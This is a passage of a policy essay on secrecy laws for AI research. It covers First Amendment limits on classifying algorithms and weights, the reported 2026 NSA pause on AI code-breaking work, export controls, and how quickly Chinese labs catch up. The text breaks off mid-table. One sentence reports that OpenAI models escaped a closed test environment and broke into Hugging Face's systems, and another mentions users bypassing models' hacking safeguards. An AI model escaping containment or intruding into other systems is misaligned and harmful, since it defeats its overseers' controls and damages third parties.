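A large model may have trillions of weights, and no engineer reads them one by one or uses them to explain an idea to a colleague. Mark and Scher compare an AI system to a skyscraper, whose plans express ideas even though its lift shafts and fire exits do not. They regard the weights as instructions to a machine, which courts probably would not protect as speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against protection, as does an article on the legal website Lawfare. Another Lawfare article argues instead that laws aimed at large language models regulate "pure speech" and should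 face strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show that the laws are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (March 2026) argues that the answers models give are expressive like any other words, and Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (March 2026) argues that many of them are protected. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, so the two papers disagree with them less than they seem to. But protecting the answers could weaken Mark and Scher's conclusion about weights, because a ban on distributing the weights would stop people from producing protected speech, much as a ban on printing presses would. Courts have not resolved the question. Lyons reports that the first judge to face it was "not prepared" to call a model's output speech, and the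 case then settled.

The policy writer Dean Ball wants to go further. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* (summer 2026), he asked which cases would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression. If courts agreed, Mark and Scher's distinction between algorithms and weights would no longer matter much. Ball also asked who besides the AI companies would have standing (the right to sue because a law has harmed them). A professor who withdrew a paper for fear of prosecution would be a good candidate, with less government business to lose than a large company.

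Mark and Scher suggest that academic research may be better protected than commercial research, because Bernstein was a student who wanted to discuss his work with other scholars, whereas a company's algorithms are its property. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the *New York Times* is also a company, and a business that chooses to publish a paper is speaking to the public just as a professor is. In practice, though, AI companies usually want to keep their methods secret, so an order not to publish would seldom stop them from saying what they wanted to.

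### Orders before publication and punishment afterwards

Declaring a method secret does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were classified, but the newspapers could print them until the government went to court. Mark and Scher therefore expect a classic prior restraint to arise when officials enforce the law against someone who is about to publish. The government would then have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which is a very demanding standard.

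If the government prosecuted the researcher after publication, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach two foreign organisations how to resolve conflicts peacefully, but the government had listed both as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a law against such help, without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher cite the case to show that future harm can justify restricting speech.

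The law in *Holder*, however, covered help given to particular organisations and did not stop anyone from publishing their views independently. The case would be good support for a ban on training the staff of a Chinese military laboratory, but much weaker support for a ban on publishing an article that anyone in the world can read.

### Could the government prove the harm?

The government would have its best chance of getting an injunction in a case of misuse. One example would be a paper describing a method that lets someone with an ordinary computer strip the safeguards from a downloadable model in an afternoon and greatly improve its ability to attack hospital networks. Many people would already have the model and need only the instructions. Once the method was online, nobody could withdraw it, and the first attacks might follow within days. A judge could reasonably compare such a paper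 to the sailing date of a troopship.

A typical improvement in training methods would cause a disaster only if someone read about it, obtained the chips and data to use it, spent weeks or months training a model, and then misused the model or lost control of it. The publisher's lawyer would point out that each step depends on other people's decisions and gives the government another chance to intervene. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren accepted a similar chain of events, but no appeals court has endorsed his reasoning.

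The argument about loss of control involves a greater harm but has less evidence behind it. Its supporters can say that the first clear demonstration might come too late for a court to act, so requiring one would make the standard impossible to meet. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown AI to be as destructive as the bomb, and warned that some judges might find loss of control too abstract. The government now has better evidence. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident makes the danger less hypothetical, but it was caused by a company's own test rather than a published paper.

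The hypothetical law would also allow a company that invented a dangerous method to build with it. A judge might well question whether an injunction against publication was necessary if the company could start using the method immediately.

The government would find it hardest to win an injunction when its aim was to protect America's lead. Helping a Chinese company catch up a few months sooner might do real damage, but it would emerge gradually over a long competition. The law's definition covers thousands of ordinary improvements, but the government would probably win an injunction only in rare cases like the hospital example.

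### Would researchers know what was secret?

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. The hypothetical law could be challenged on both grounds.

A doctoral student might find that showing a small model its training data in a different order cuts the computing power needed by 8 per cent. She could not tell whether 8 per cent is a "material" improvement, or whether the method also works on frontier models, because only a few companies can afford to test it. Those companies keep their methods secret, so they may have been using a better version for years. If she instead showed that a popular technique does not work, her paper might still be data "concerning" methods of improvement, since competitors could learn from it what to avoid.

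The Atomic Energy Act's definition is also very broad, but it concerns physical things, so a physicist usually knows whether she is working on, say, plutonium. A computer scientist cannot always tell whether her work will improve the training of frontier models. Which models count as frontier also changes whenever a company releases a better model.

The government could answer that the law punishes only people who have reason to believe that disclosure will harm the United States or help another country. In 1941 the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to similar words in the Espionage Act, partly because the law applied only to people who acted in bad faith. This requirement would protect the student from prison if she honestly thought her result was minor, but she would still not know whether she was allowed to publish.

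Officials could instead notify researchers in writing before the law applied to them, much as they warned *The Progressive*'s editors in 1979. This would solve most of the problem, but information would then become secret only after an official decision, so the law would no longer be a born-secret law.

A detailed public list of forbidden methods would also give clear notice, but it would reveal to foreign laboratories which ideas American officials thought important. If the government kept the list secret, it would create what the legal scholar Dakota Rudesill calls "secret law". He defines the term as legal authorities that people must obey but that the government withholds from the public (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2016).

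Something similar has already happened with AI models. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which lets developers voluntarily give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A company that deals regularly with the NSA can at least ask whether its models are covered. A criminal law with secret terms would be much harder to defend, especially if it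 applied to people with no contact in the government.

### Review, appeal and compensation

Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect when officials can block speech in advance: clear standards, a quick decision, review by a judge, and a rule that the government must justify its refusal. The hypothetical law includes none of them. A researcher could ask the Secretary to declassify a method, but the Secretary would have no deadline, and other laboratories might publish before an answer came.

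Congress could add a deadline, for example by giving officials two weeks to decide and then requiring them to defend the decision before a judge, with security-cleared lawyers representing the researcher. The government can sometimes act before a hearing when the public is in danger, as when inspectors seize diseased food, but it must let the owner contest the decision afterwards.

Changing the definition would also be slow. Under the normal procedure for important regulations, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposal, the public has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final version can need another 90 days of review. These steps can take seven to eight months in total, not counting the time officials spend writing the rule. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given result had halved about that often,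 so a threshold might be out of date by the time it took effect.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI secrecy rules from these steps. The law already exempts some rules on military and foreign affairs from public comment. But public comment would let outside researchers warn officials that a definition covered harmless work, and without it they would have more reason to complain of vagueness.

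Inventors might also demand payment, since the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Mark and Scher leave this question aside, though they say money a developer has already spent may give it a claim. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. A large company that could still use its method privately would lose little, while a start-up that could not describe its only invention to investors might lose everything. But the start-up would have the same trouble proving the size of its loss as inventors under patent secrecy orders.

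### Why prosecutions are rare

Prosecutors seldom charge anyone with disclosing Restricted Data. They often prefer the Espionage Act, even when a spy passes on nuclear secrets. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, a former American army engineer arrested in 2008, who had given an Israeli agent documents that included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him with espionage offences.

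Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data about submarine reactors. He had tried to sell it to an undercover FBI agent he believed was a foreign official. Toebbe had a security clearance and wanted money from another country, so his intent was easy to prove. A private researcher who publishes for other scientists would be much harder to convict.

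Trials can also spread the secret. Prosecutors may have to show that the information was genuine and sensitive, and the defence may demand more classified evidence. Judges have special procedures for handling such evidence, but agencies often prefer to dismiss the leaker or withdraw their clearance. These punishments have little effect on someone who has no government job or clearance.

An AI prosecution could be especially revealing because the government would have to persuade a jury that the paper's method materially improved frontier models. Official confirmation that the method works on a large scale could help a foreign laboratory more than the paper itself.

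An AI secrecy law would therefore mainly deter people who have something to lose even if nobody prosecutes them. Large companies want government contracts and permission to export, universities have cautious lawyers, and foreign students worry about their visas. The law would do less to stop an anonymous author, a researcher abroad or someone who believed strongly that the public should know. If prosecutors never brought a case, courts might never rule on the law, and researchers could go on obeying it for decades, as they have with the born-secret rule for nuclear information.

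### Safer routes

**Secrecy agreements.** In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ordered Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to give up his profits from a book on the fall of South Vietnam because he had broken an agreement to show the agency anything he wrote about it before publication. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The government could ask researchers at the leading AI companies to sign similar agreements in return for clearances and access to classified work. The restrictions on AI code-breaking research that the NSA was weighing in December 2026 reportedly include a clearance requirement (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

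Such agreements bind only the people who sign them, and the student with the 8 per cent improvement has not signed one. If Congress made everyone sign before they could do AI research, the agreement would in effect be a compulsory licence, and the government could rely much less on *Snepp* to defend it.

A government agency that pays for research can require the contractor to keep the results secret. Such terms are common, and the contractor can refuse the money. But the leading companies pay for much of their own research, and the government has limited power to restrict that research through contracts. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS. By similar reasoning, a company that sells a chatbot to the army should not have to give up its right to publish unrelated research.

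Export controls let the government restrict sending technical data to foreigners, and courts have generally been willing to enforce them for software. In 2008 a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although he argued that code was speech. According to the Center for American Progress, the government also applied export controls to two finished Anthropic models in June 2026, forcing their removal from public access.

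Export controls suit the aim of protecting a national lead because American companies can still share methods at home. But the controls do not usually apply to published information, so a researcher can avoid them by publishing. Requiring a licence to publish would close that gap, but it would face the objections raised in Bernstein. Export controls also do not stop an American company from building something dangerous.

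**Licensing of model releases.** Mark and Scher consider a licensing system easier to defend than classifying research. A regulator would test a finished model for dangerous abilities before the developer could release it. If courts do not treat weights as speech, or if they regard the tests as neutral about what a model says, the government would not have to meet the standard for a classic prior restraint. It would still need clear rules, quick decisions and an appeal. Congress would also have to create the system, since Trump's order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of the development, publication or release of models, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

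A licence to release a model would not keep the method behind it secret. The developer could publish the method in full, and a foreign company could use it to train its own model. The licence also would not apply to a model that a company used only internally, unless Congress extended the rules to development. People who fear loss of control are likely to worry most about such models, because a company's most capable model may be one it has not released.

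## The 2026 pause in AI research on code-breaking

In autumn 2026, according to news reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked three American AI companies to pause research on breaking codes. Unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography in everyday use. The government has not publicly cited any law requiring a pause, and the companies apparently agreed. As far as is publicly known, this is the closest the government has come to making AI research secret.

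Officials and the companies have publicly confirmed the discoveries. Almost everything known about the pause and about stricter rules that may follow comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### What the companies and officials have confirmed

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. In recent months, researchers at the two companies, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the American government. The companies gave no technical details, but said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always been there.

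Weaknesses of this kind are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. A public-key cipher relies on a calculation that is easy to do but extremely slow to reverse. If someone finds a faster way to reverse it, correcting one company's program will not help, and everyone who uses the cipher may have to replace it. Newer methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, already exist as replacements. They use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) post-quantum standards.

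On 2 December the NSA had already told the owners of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computer networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A message sent today may therefore be at risk from an attack that nobody can carry out for years. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the agency urged operators to prepare to change ciphers quickly, ahead of a deadline on 1 January.

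American officials said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery but played down the immediate danger. But eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, called for a move to the new methods as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. He advised organisations to assume that two of the most widely used kinds of encryption were at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

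In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They were also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including models used only by their own staff, to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on common ciphers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

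They defended testing models for code-breaking ability as good practice, and cited a warning that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did not mention a pause. The White House shared the statement on social media, along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who praised the companies' cooperation with the government.

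Anthropic had also openly published AI-assisted findings on lattice cryptography, one of the main foundations of the post-quantum methods, on 30 November. The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (2026) wrote in a Fortune article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that the new attack on certain lattices would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. The findings did not improve known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. They are separate from the weaknesses that the companies reported privately.

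### What anonymous sources say about the pause

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) reports that the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that works with AI developers, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

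Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's nearly stopped in November, according to a Reuters report of 6 December that Geo News reprinted. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had paused too. In mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Information first reported this instruction, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

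On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. If the report is correct, the agency wanted to control the research rather than end it. The newspaper also reported that the NSA had been running its own tests of cryptographic standards with AI in recent months and was keeping the results secret.

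Reuters's sources said all three companies had paused, but VandeHei could not establish whether they all had. Several news organisations reported on the affair within a week, but some may have relied on the same people, so the number of reports is weak evidence that they are right. How much research the pause covers is also unclear. Anthropic released its lattice papers after its pause reportedly began. It may have finished them earlier, or the NSA may have objected only to work on ciphers now in use.

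The findings may be less dramatic than some people feared. Two people familiar with them told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites, banking and email. Prince's advice is consistent with this, since an organisation may reasonably replace a cipher before anyone breaks it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to publicly confirming the pause, on a podcast released on 6 December. He said the government had "correctly" decided that it should control how such sensitive work was done and "who sees what when". The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters's questions.

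### The rules the NSA is considering

Reuters's sources said that the NSA was weighing three kinds of restriction and had shared its proposals with the companies.

People in the AI industry would need a security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. Officials have rarely required clearances for theoretical science, and in this case the classified information would be the companies' own research.

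**Limits on customers.** AI companies would have to make it harder for commercial users to find weaknesses in ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI say they already do this voluntarily. They will probably have trouble telling attackers from defenders, because an engineer who checks whether a bank's encryption is sound may ask a model the same questions as someone who wants to break it. The safeguards, like the filters for nuclear information, would not restrain users of downloadable models.

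The NSA would see any significant findings from AI code-breaking before others did. In the voluntary review of the 1980s, cryptographers decided what to show the agency. Reuters did not report whether the NSA could then forbid publication, which would be a much greater power than early notice.

Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Constantin (2026) listed the same unknowns the next day in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*. The rules might need no new law if a few companies accepted them as conditions of working with the NSA. To apply them to every researcher who used AI to study ciphers, the government would need a legal power that it has not identified.

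Ordinary classification would not easily cover a discovery that Anthropic makes with its own staff and computers, because that discovery is not obviously the government's information. However, if members of the small team described by the New York Times worked for the NSA under contract, officials could probably classify their results. Publishing classified information about American codes is a crime even for outsiders, so the legal risk could then extend to people who had never agreed to keep the results secret.

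The government could also use export controls, as it had against an AI company only months earlier. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it could not give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to *Under the Radar*, an account by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration. Lutnick reportedly acted after learning that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, and officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The Commerce Department partly relaxed the ban on 26 June and lifted it from Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic made progress on its safeguards. The government had therefore taken a leading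 model off the market for more than two weeks without a new law. But the letter reportedly named only those two models, so Anthropic's foreign staff could apparently have used a more capable successor.

### How the pause differs from Restricted Data

A statute with criminal penalties protects Restricted Data, but nobody has reported a penalty for refusing the NSA's request. A company that refused might still lose the government's goodwill, a risk Anthropic had good reason to take seriously after June. A professor who had received no request could continue the same research, but the born-secret rule would apply to the professor too.

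The pause also covers what AI models discover, while a law modelled on Restricted Data would cover the methods used to build them. Anthropic can stop asking its models to attack ciphers and still make them better at mathematics, so its next model may be better at code-breaking even if nobody at the company has worked on cryptography. The pause therefore does little to protect American training methods from China, and almost nothing to delay superintelligence.

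The findings were not born secret, so the companies had to notice that they were dangerous, report them and restrict access. A compulsory first look by officials would bring the system closer to the nuclear one, because researchers would have to treat a significant result as sensitive before any official had examined it. They would also have to decide which results were significant, even though an apparently minor result in mathematics can become important when combined with another.

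Published rules govern the release of Restricted Data, but the NSA has not announced how long the pause will last or what would end it. Because the pause is informal, it is easy to lift, but a researcher who objects has no written order to challenge in court.

VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and sometimes delays them. He wrote that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and likened this to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decisions were sensible. Companies also cannot easily learn from the government's decisions about their competitors if those decisions are secret.

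### Who should decide

Altman argued that encryption is unusual. On the podcast, made by Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, he called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government had an especially strong interest in it. This distinction is reasonable because governments depend on ciphers to protect their own secrets, and the NSA knows things about codes that the companies do not. His reasoning does not extend to AI research in general, since he called encryption "a little bit of special case".

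Intelligence officials also worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. A pause reduces this risk because spies cannot steal results that nobody has found. The secrecy may not need to be permanent, because if the government can keep an attack secret until most organisations have changed their ciphers, the attack will do much less harm when it becomes public. VandeHei considered the cooperation between companies and officials "smart, proactive thinking", and noted that the NSA had issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

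Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right in the long run, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate discoveries suggest that others could find the same weaknesses. But the government could still gain useful time before losing its monopoly, depending on how soon foreign laboratories make the discoveries, which nobody outside them knows. The public warning may have helped those laboratories a little by confirming that the weaknesses existed, though the government could hardly have persuaded people to replace their ciphers without it.

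Goldwasser supported caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, because officials and companies need time to assess the threat and fix the systems. But she opposed slowing the research, because people can trust a cipher only after many capable researchers have tried and failed to break it. She also doubted that mathematical discoveries would stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers have made the same argument for decades.

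Her distinction weakens the case for a general pause. The companies can keep a dangerous attack secret while they look for others, as they already do with the findings they reported. If they stop looking, they may not learn which systems people should replace first, or whether the replacements are sound. The risk of theft is a better reason to tighten security around the research than to end it, unless the companies cannot provide that security, and officials may well doubt that they can.

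The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, also objected to the proposed rules. Castro (2026) argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restricting the search for weaknesses would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. His example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Government agencies would have held copies of its keys so that they could read communications when authorised. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw in the design, and the administration eventually abandoned it. A rule that let only approved people look for such flaws could have kept Blaze from finding it.

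Castro's other example is the NSA's secret attempt to weaken cryptography, revealed in 2013 by documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The agency had influenced a NIST standard for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys, and NIST later withdrew the method. An agency that both protects American communications and reads foreign ones may be tempted to keep a newly discovered weakness for its own use. The December warning is evidence that the NSA did not simply do that this time. But under a first-look rule the public would have to trust it to make the same choice every time, usually without knowing that a weakness had been found.

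By 7 December the proposals had led to a public dispute. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts insisted that controls on the research would harm national security.

### The costs so far

One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. By these figures, the pause could use up about two-thirds of the American lead, but only in code-breaking, and only if Chinese laboratories were working on it at full speed. Anthropic's other research has presumably continued, and the 90-day estimate is for AI models in general.

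The delay could still matter for defence. One source complained that leading American companies had nearly stopped this research just when people most needed to know how weak the older ciphers were. Both sources said that AI researchers and cryptographers at the companies are frustrated.

The second source said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers in a way that barred them from reading it. American companies would have to seek exemptions for these experts or give the research to American staff. The America First Policy Institute, which regards foreign employees as a security risk, says more than half the researchers at the top AI companies are foreign nationals. If cryptography teams are similar, a clearance rule could exclude many of the people who know the most about the weaknesses.

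## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

Without spies, American secrecy might have delayed the Soviet atomic bomb by another year or two, but it hardly slowed academic cryptography. An AI training method is mathematics and software, like a cipher. A company that learns the method still needs large numbers of scarce chips to build a frontier model, much as a government with a bomb design still needs plutonium.

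| | Nuclear weapons data | Cryptography research | AI algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials define the secret subject in advance? | Mostly: weapons, and the making and use of bomb material | Partly: ciphers and ways to break them, though the mathematics has other uses | Poorly: a method's importance may appear only in large-scale tests |
| Who already knows the field? | In 1940, a fairly small group of physicists, most of whom accepted secrecy | In 1977, a small academic field; by the early 1980s, an international one | Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, in several countries |
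| Does using the knowledge take something scarce? | Yes: plutonium or enriched uranium | No: an ordinary computer is enough | Yes for frontier models, but not for many experiments |
| How much ordinary business depends on it? | Little outside nuclear power | Little in 1977, but a great deal by the late 1990s | A great deal |
| Do rivals publish? | Seldom, on weapons | Yes | Leading American companies seldom do; Chinese companies often do |
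| Do outsiders need the information to check safety? | For reactors and test fallout, but seldom for weapon designs | Yes: people trust a cipher after others have failed to break it | Yes for risks and test results, and sometimes for methods |

### Defining the secret in advance

In 1946, Congress could name the subjects it wanted to keep secret because the bomb already existed. Officials would often have to decide whether to classify an AI method before anyone knew what it would lead to.

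*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer ways of building language models at different amounts of computing power. In small training runs, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the design it replaced. In runs 30 times larger, it was 26 times as efficient, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, which researches AI trends. A researcher who tested both designs only on small models would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger scale.

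Most of the gains in those experiments came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A very short list of secrets would have covered most of the progress, but nobody could have written that list beforehand.

### Who knows, and who publishes

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, although far fewer may be critical to it. They work for many companies, and no one government can supervise them all. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek, one of the Chinese companies, before early 2025, when its success wiped about $1 trillion off American technology shares. An official judging in 2024 what China already knew might easily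 have overlooked it.

Chinese developers often release their models' weights and describe their methods in technical reports. American companies can read these reports, so keeping only American research secret could give those companies an advantage for as long as Chinese companies keep publishing. But Chinese companies may stop. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba, a large Chinese developer, had recently shown signs of releasing fewer open models.

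Secrecy would also disrupt a much larger business than it did in the 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission stopped private centrifuge research by dealing with four companies. American technology companies are now building data centres on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak, according to Epoch AI. If secrecy made American models worse or more expensive, some customers would switch to Chinese ones. Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported.

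### Are chips the new uranium?

Supporters of classification can answer that secrecy does not have to be perfect if thieves lack the chips to use what they steal. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates why such a gap matters with a deliberately extreme model in which algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. In that model, a developer whose computing power stayed fixed would eventually gain nothing from better algorithms.

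The comparison with uranium is good for today's frontier models but gets worse with time, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI ability. No improvement in design will let anyone make an atomic bomb from a few grams of plutonium.

Keeping those methods secret would help chip controls last longer, and that is a sound argument for a worldwide ban. The argument is weaker for an American secrecy law, because Chinese researchers' own discoveries would also reduce the number of chips they need. Control of bomb material probably did more than secrecy to limit the number of nuclear powers, so if chips resemble uranium, governments have a better reason to control chips than to classify ideas.

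### How quickly rivals catch up

Outsiders cannot see when a company invents a method, but they can compare finished models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched major open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) to the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on the same index. The lag is the time between the two releases.

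By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in early 2025. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind in July 2026, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December, the successor's lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American company therefore trailed a Chinese one by about three months, which suggests that nationality is a poor guide to who has the best methods.

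Other measurements differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI (2026) found an average of four months between January and May 2026. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

China's lag also depends on the skill. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in tests of one kind of programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found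 K3 significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models, so Amodei may have been right about hacking. For a government that fears misuse, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the lag in general scores.

These figures don't directly measure how fast methods spread, because companies on both sides may have better unreleased models. But they suggest that rivals seldom start from nothing. Epoch AI gives three months as an example length for a training run, so a developer that matches a model 64 days after its release was probably already using similar methods or had a strong model it could improve quickly.

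### How the knowledge travels

Theft is the route that worries officials most. Besides the known thefts from OpenAI and Google, Toner described an April 2026 breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers. Hackers took four terabytes of data, much of it probably useful for training advanced models. These cases show that theft is a real danger, but they do not connect a stolen method to a particular rival's model.

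Toner says algorithmic secrets also move frequently between companies and countries when researchers change jobs. Epoch AI points out that the secrets move in both directions and American companies may gain more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there.

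Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a developer approach a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computing power. Distillation can require relatively little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. But *Kimi K3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation accounts for at most a small part of the Kimi K3 model's success.

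Selling an AI system also shows rivals that its approach works, which can be a valuable hint even if the company hides the details. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less computing power. In biology, a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months.

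Independent rediscovery is the hardest route to prove, because outsiders can seldom rule out a leak. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The result settles a question from the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are. Because both companies had the answer at nearly the same time, neither could have kept it secret for long. But one may have hurried its release because of the other, so the release date does not show when each found its proof. A computer can also check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method may require expensive trials.

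The evidence does not show how much each route contributed to China's progress. A classification law could have the most effect on staff who move or publish.

### What a secret is worth

Suppose better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of computing power by *g* each year. Keeping them secret for *t* years then multiplies the leader's effective computing power by *g*<sup>*t*</sup> relative to a rival with the same number of chips. If *g* is 3, 90 days of secrecy gives a factor of about 1.3, equivalent to having 30 per cent more chips. One year gives a factor of 3, and four years give 81.

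Estimates of *g* vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found about 1.6 with data and model size held constant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study. At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls.

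The best single figure is probably 10, from Epoch AI's essay on the drivers of progress, because it tries to include improvements made after a model's main training. But the essay gives an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and its author acknowledges that the estimate could easily change.

| Yearly improvement (*g*) | Secret kept for 90 days | One year | Four years |
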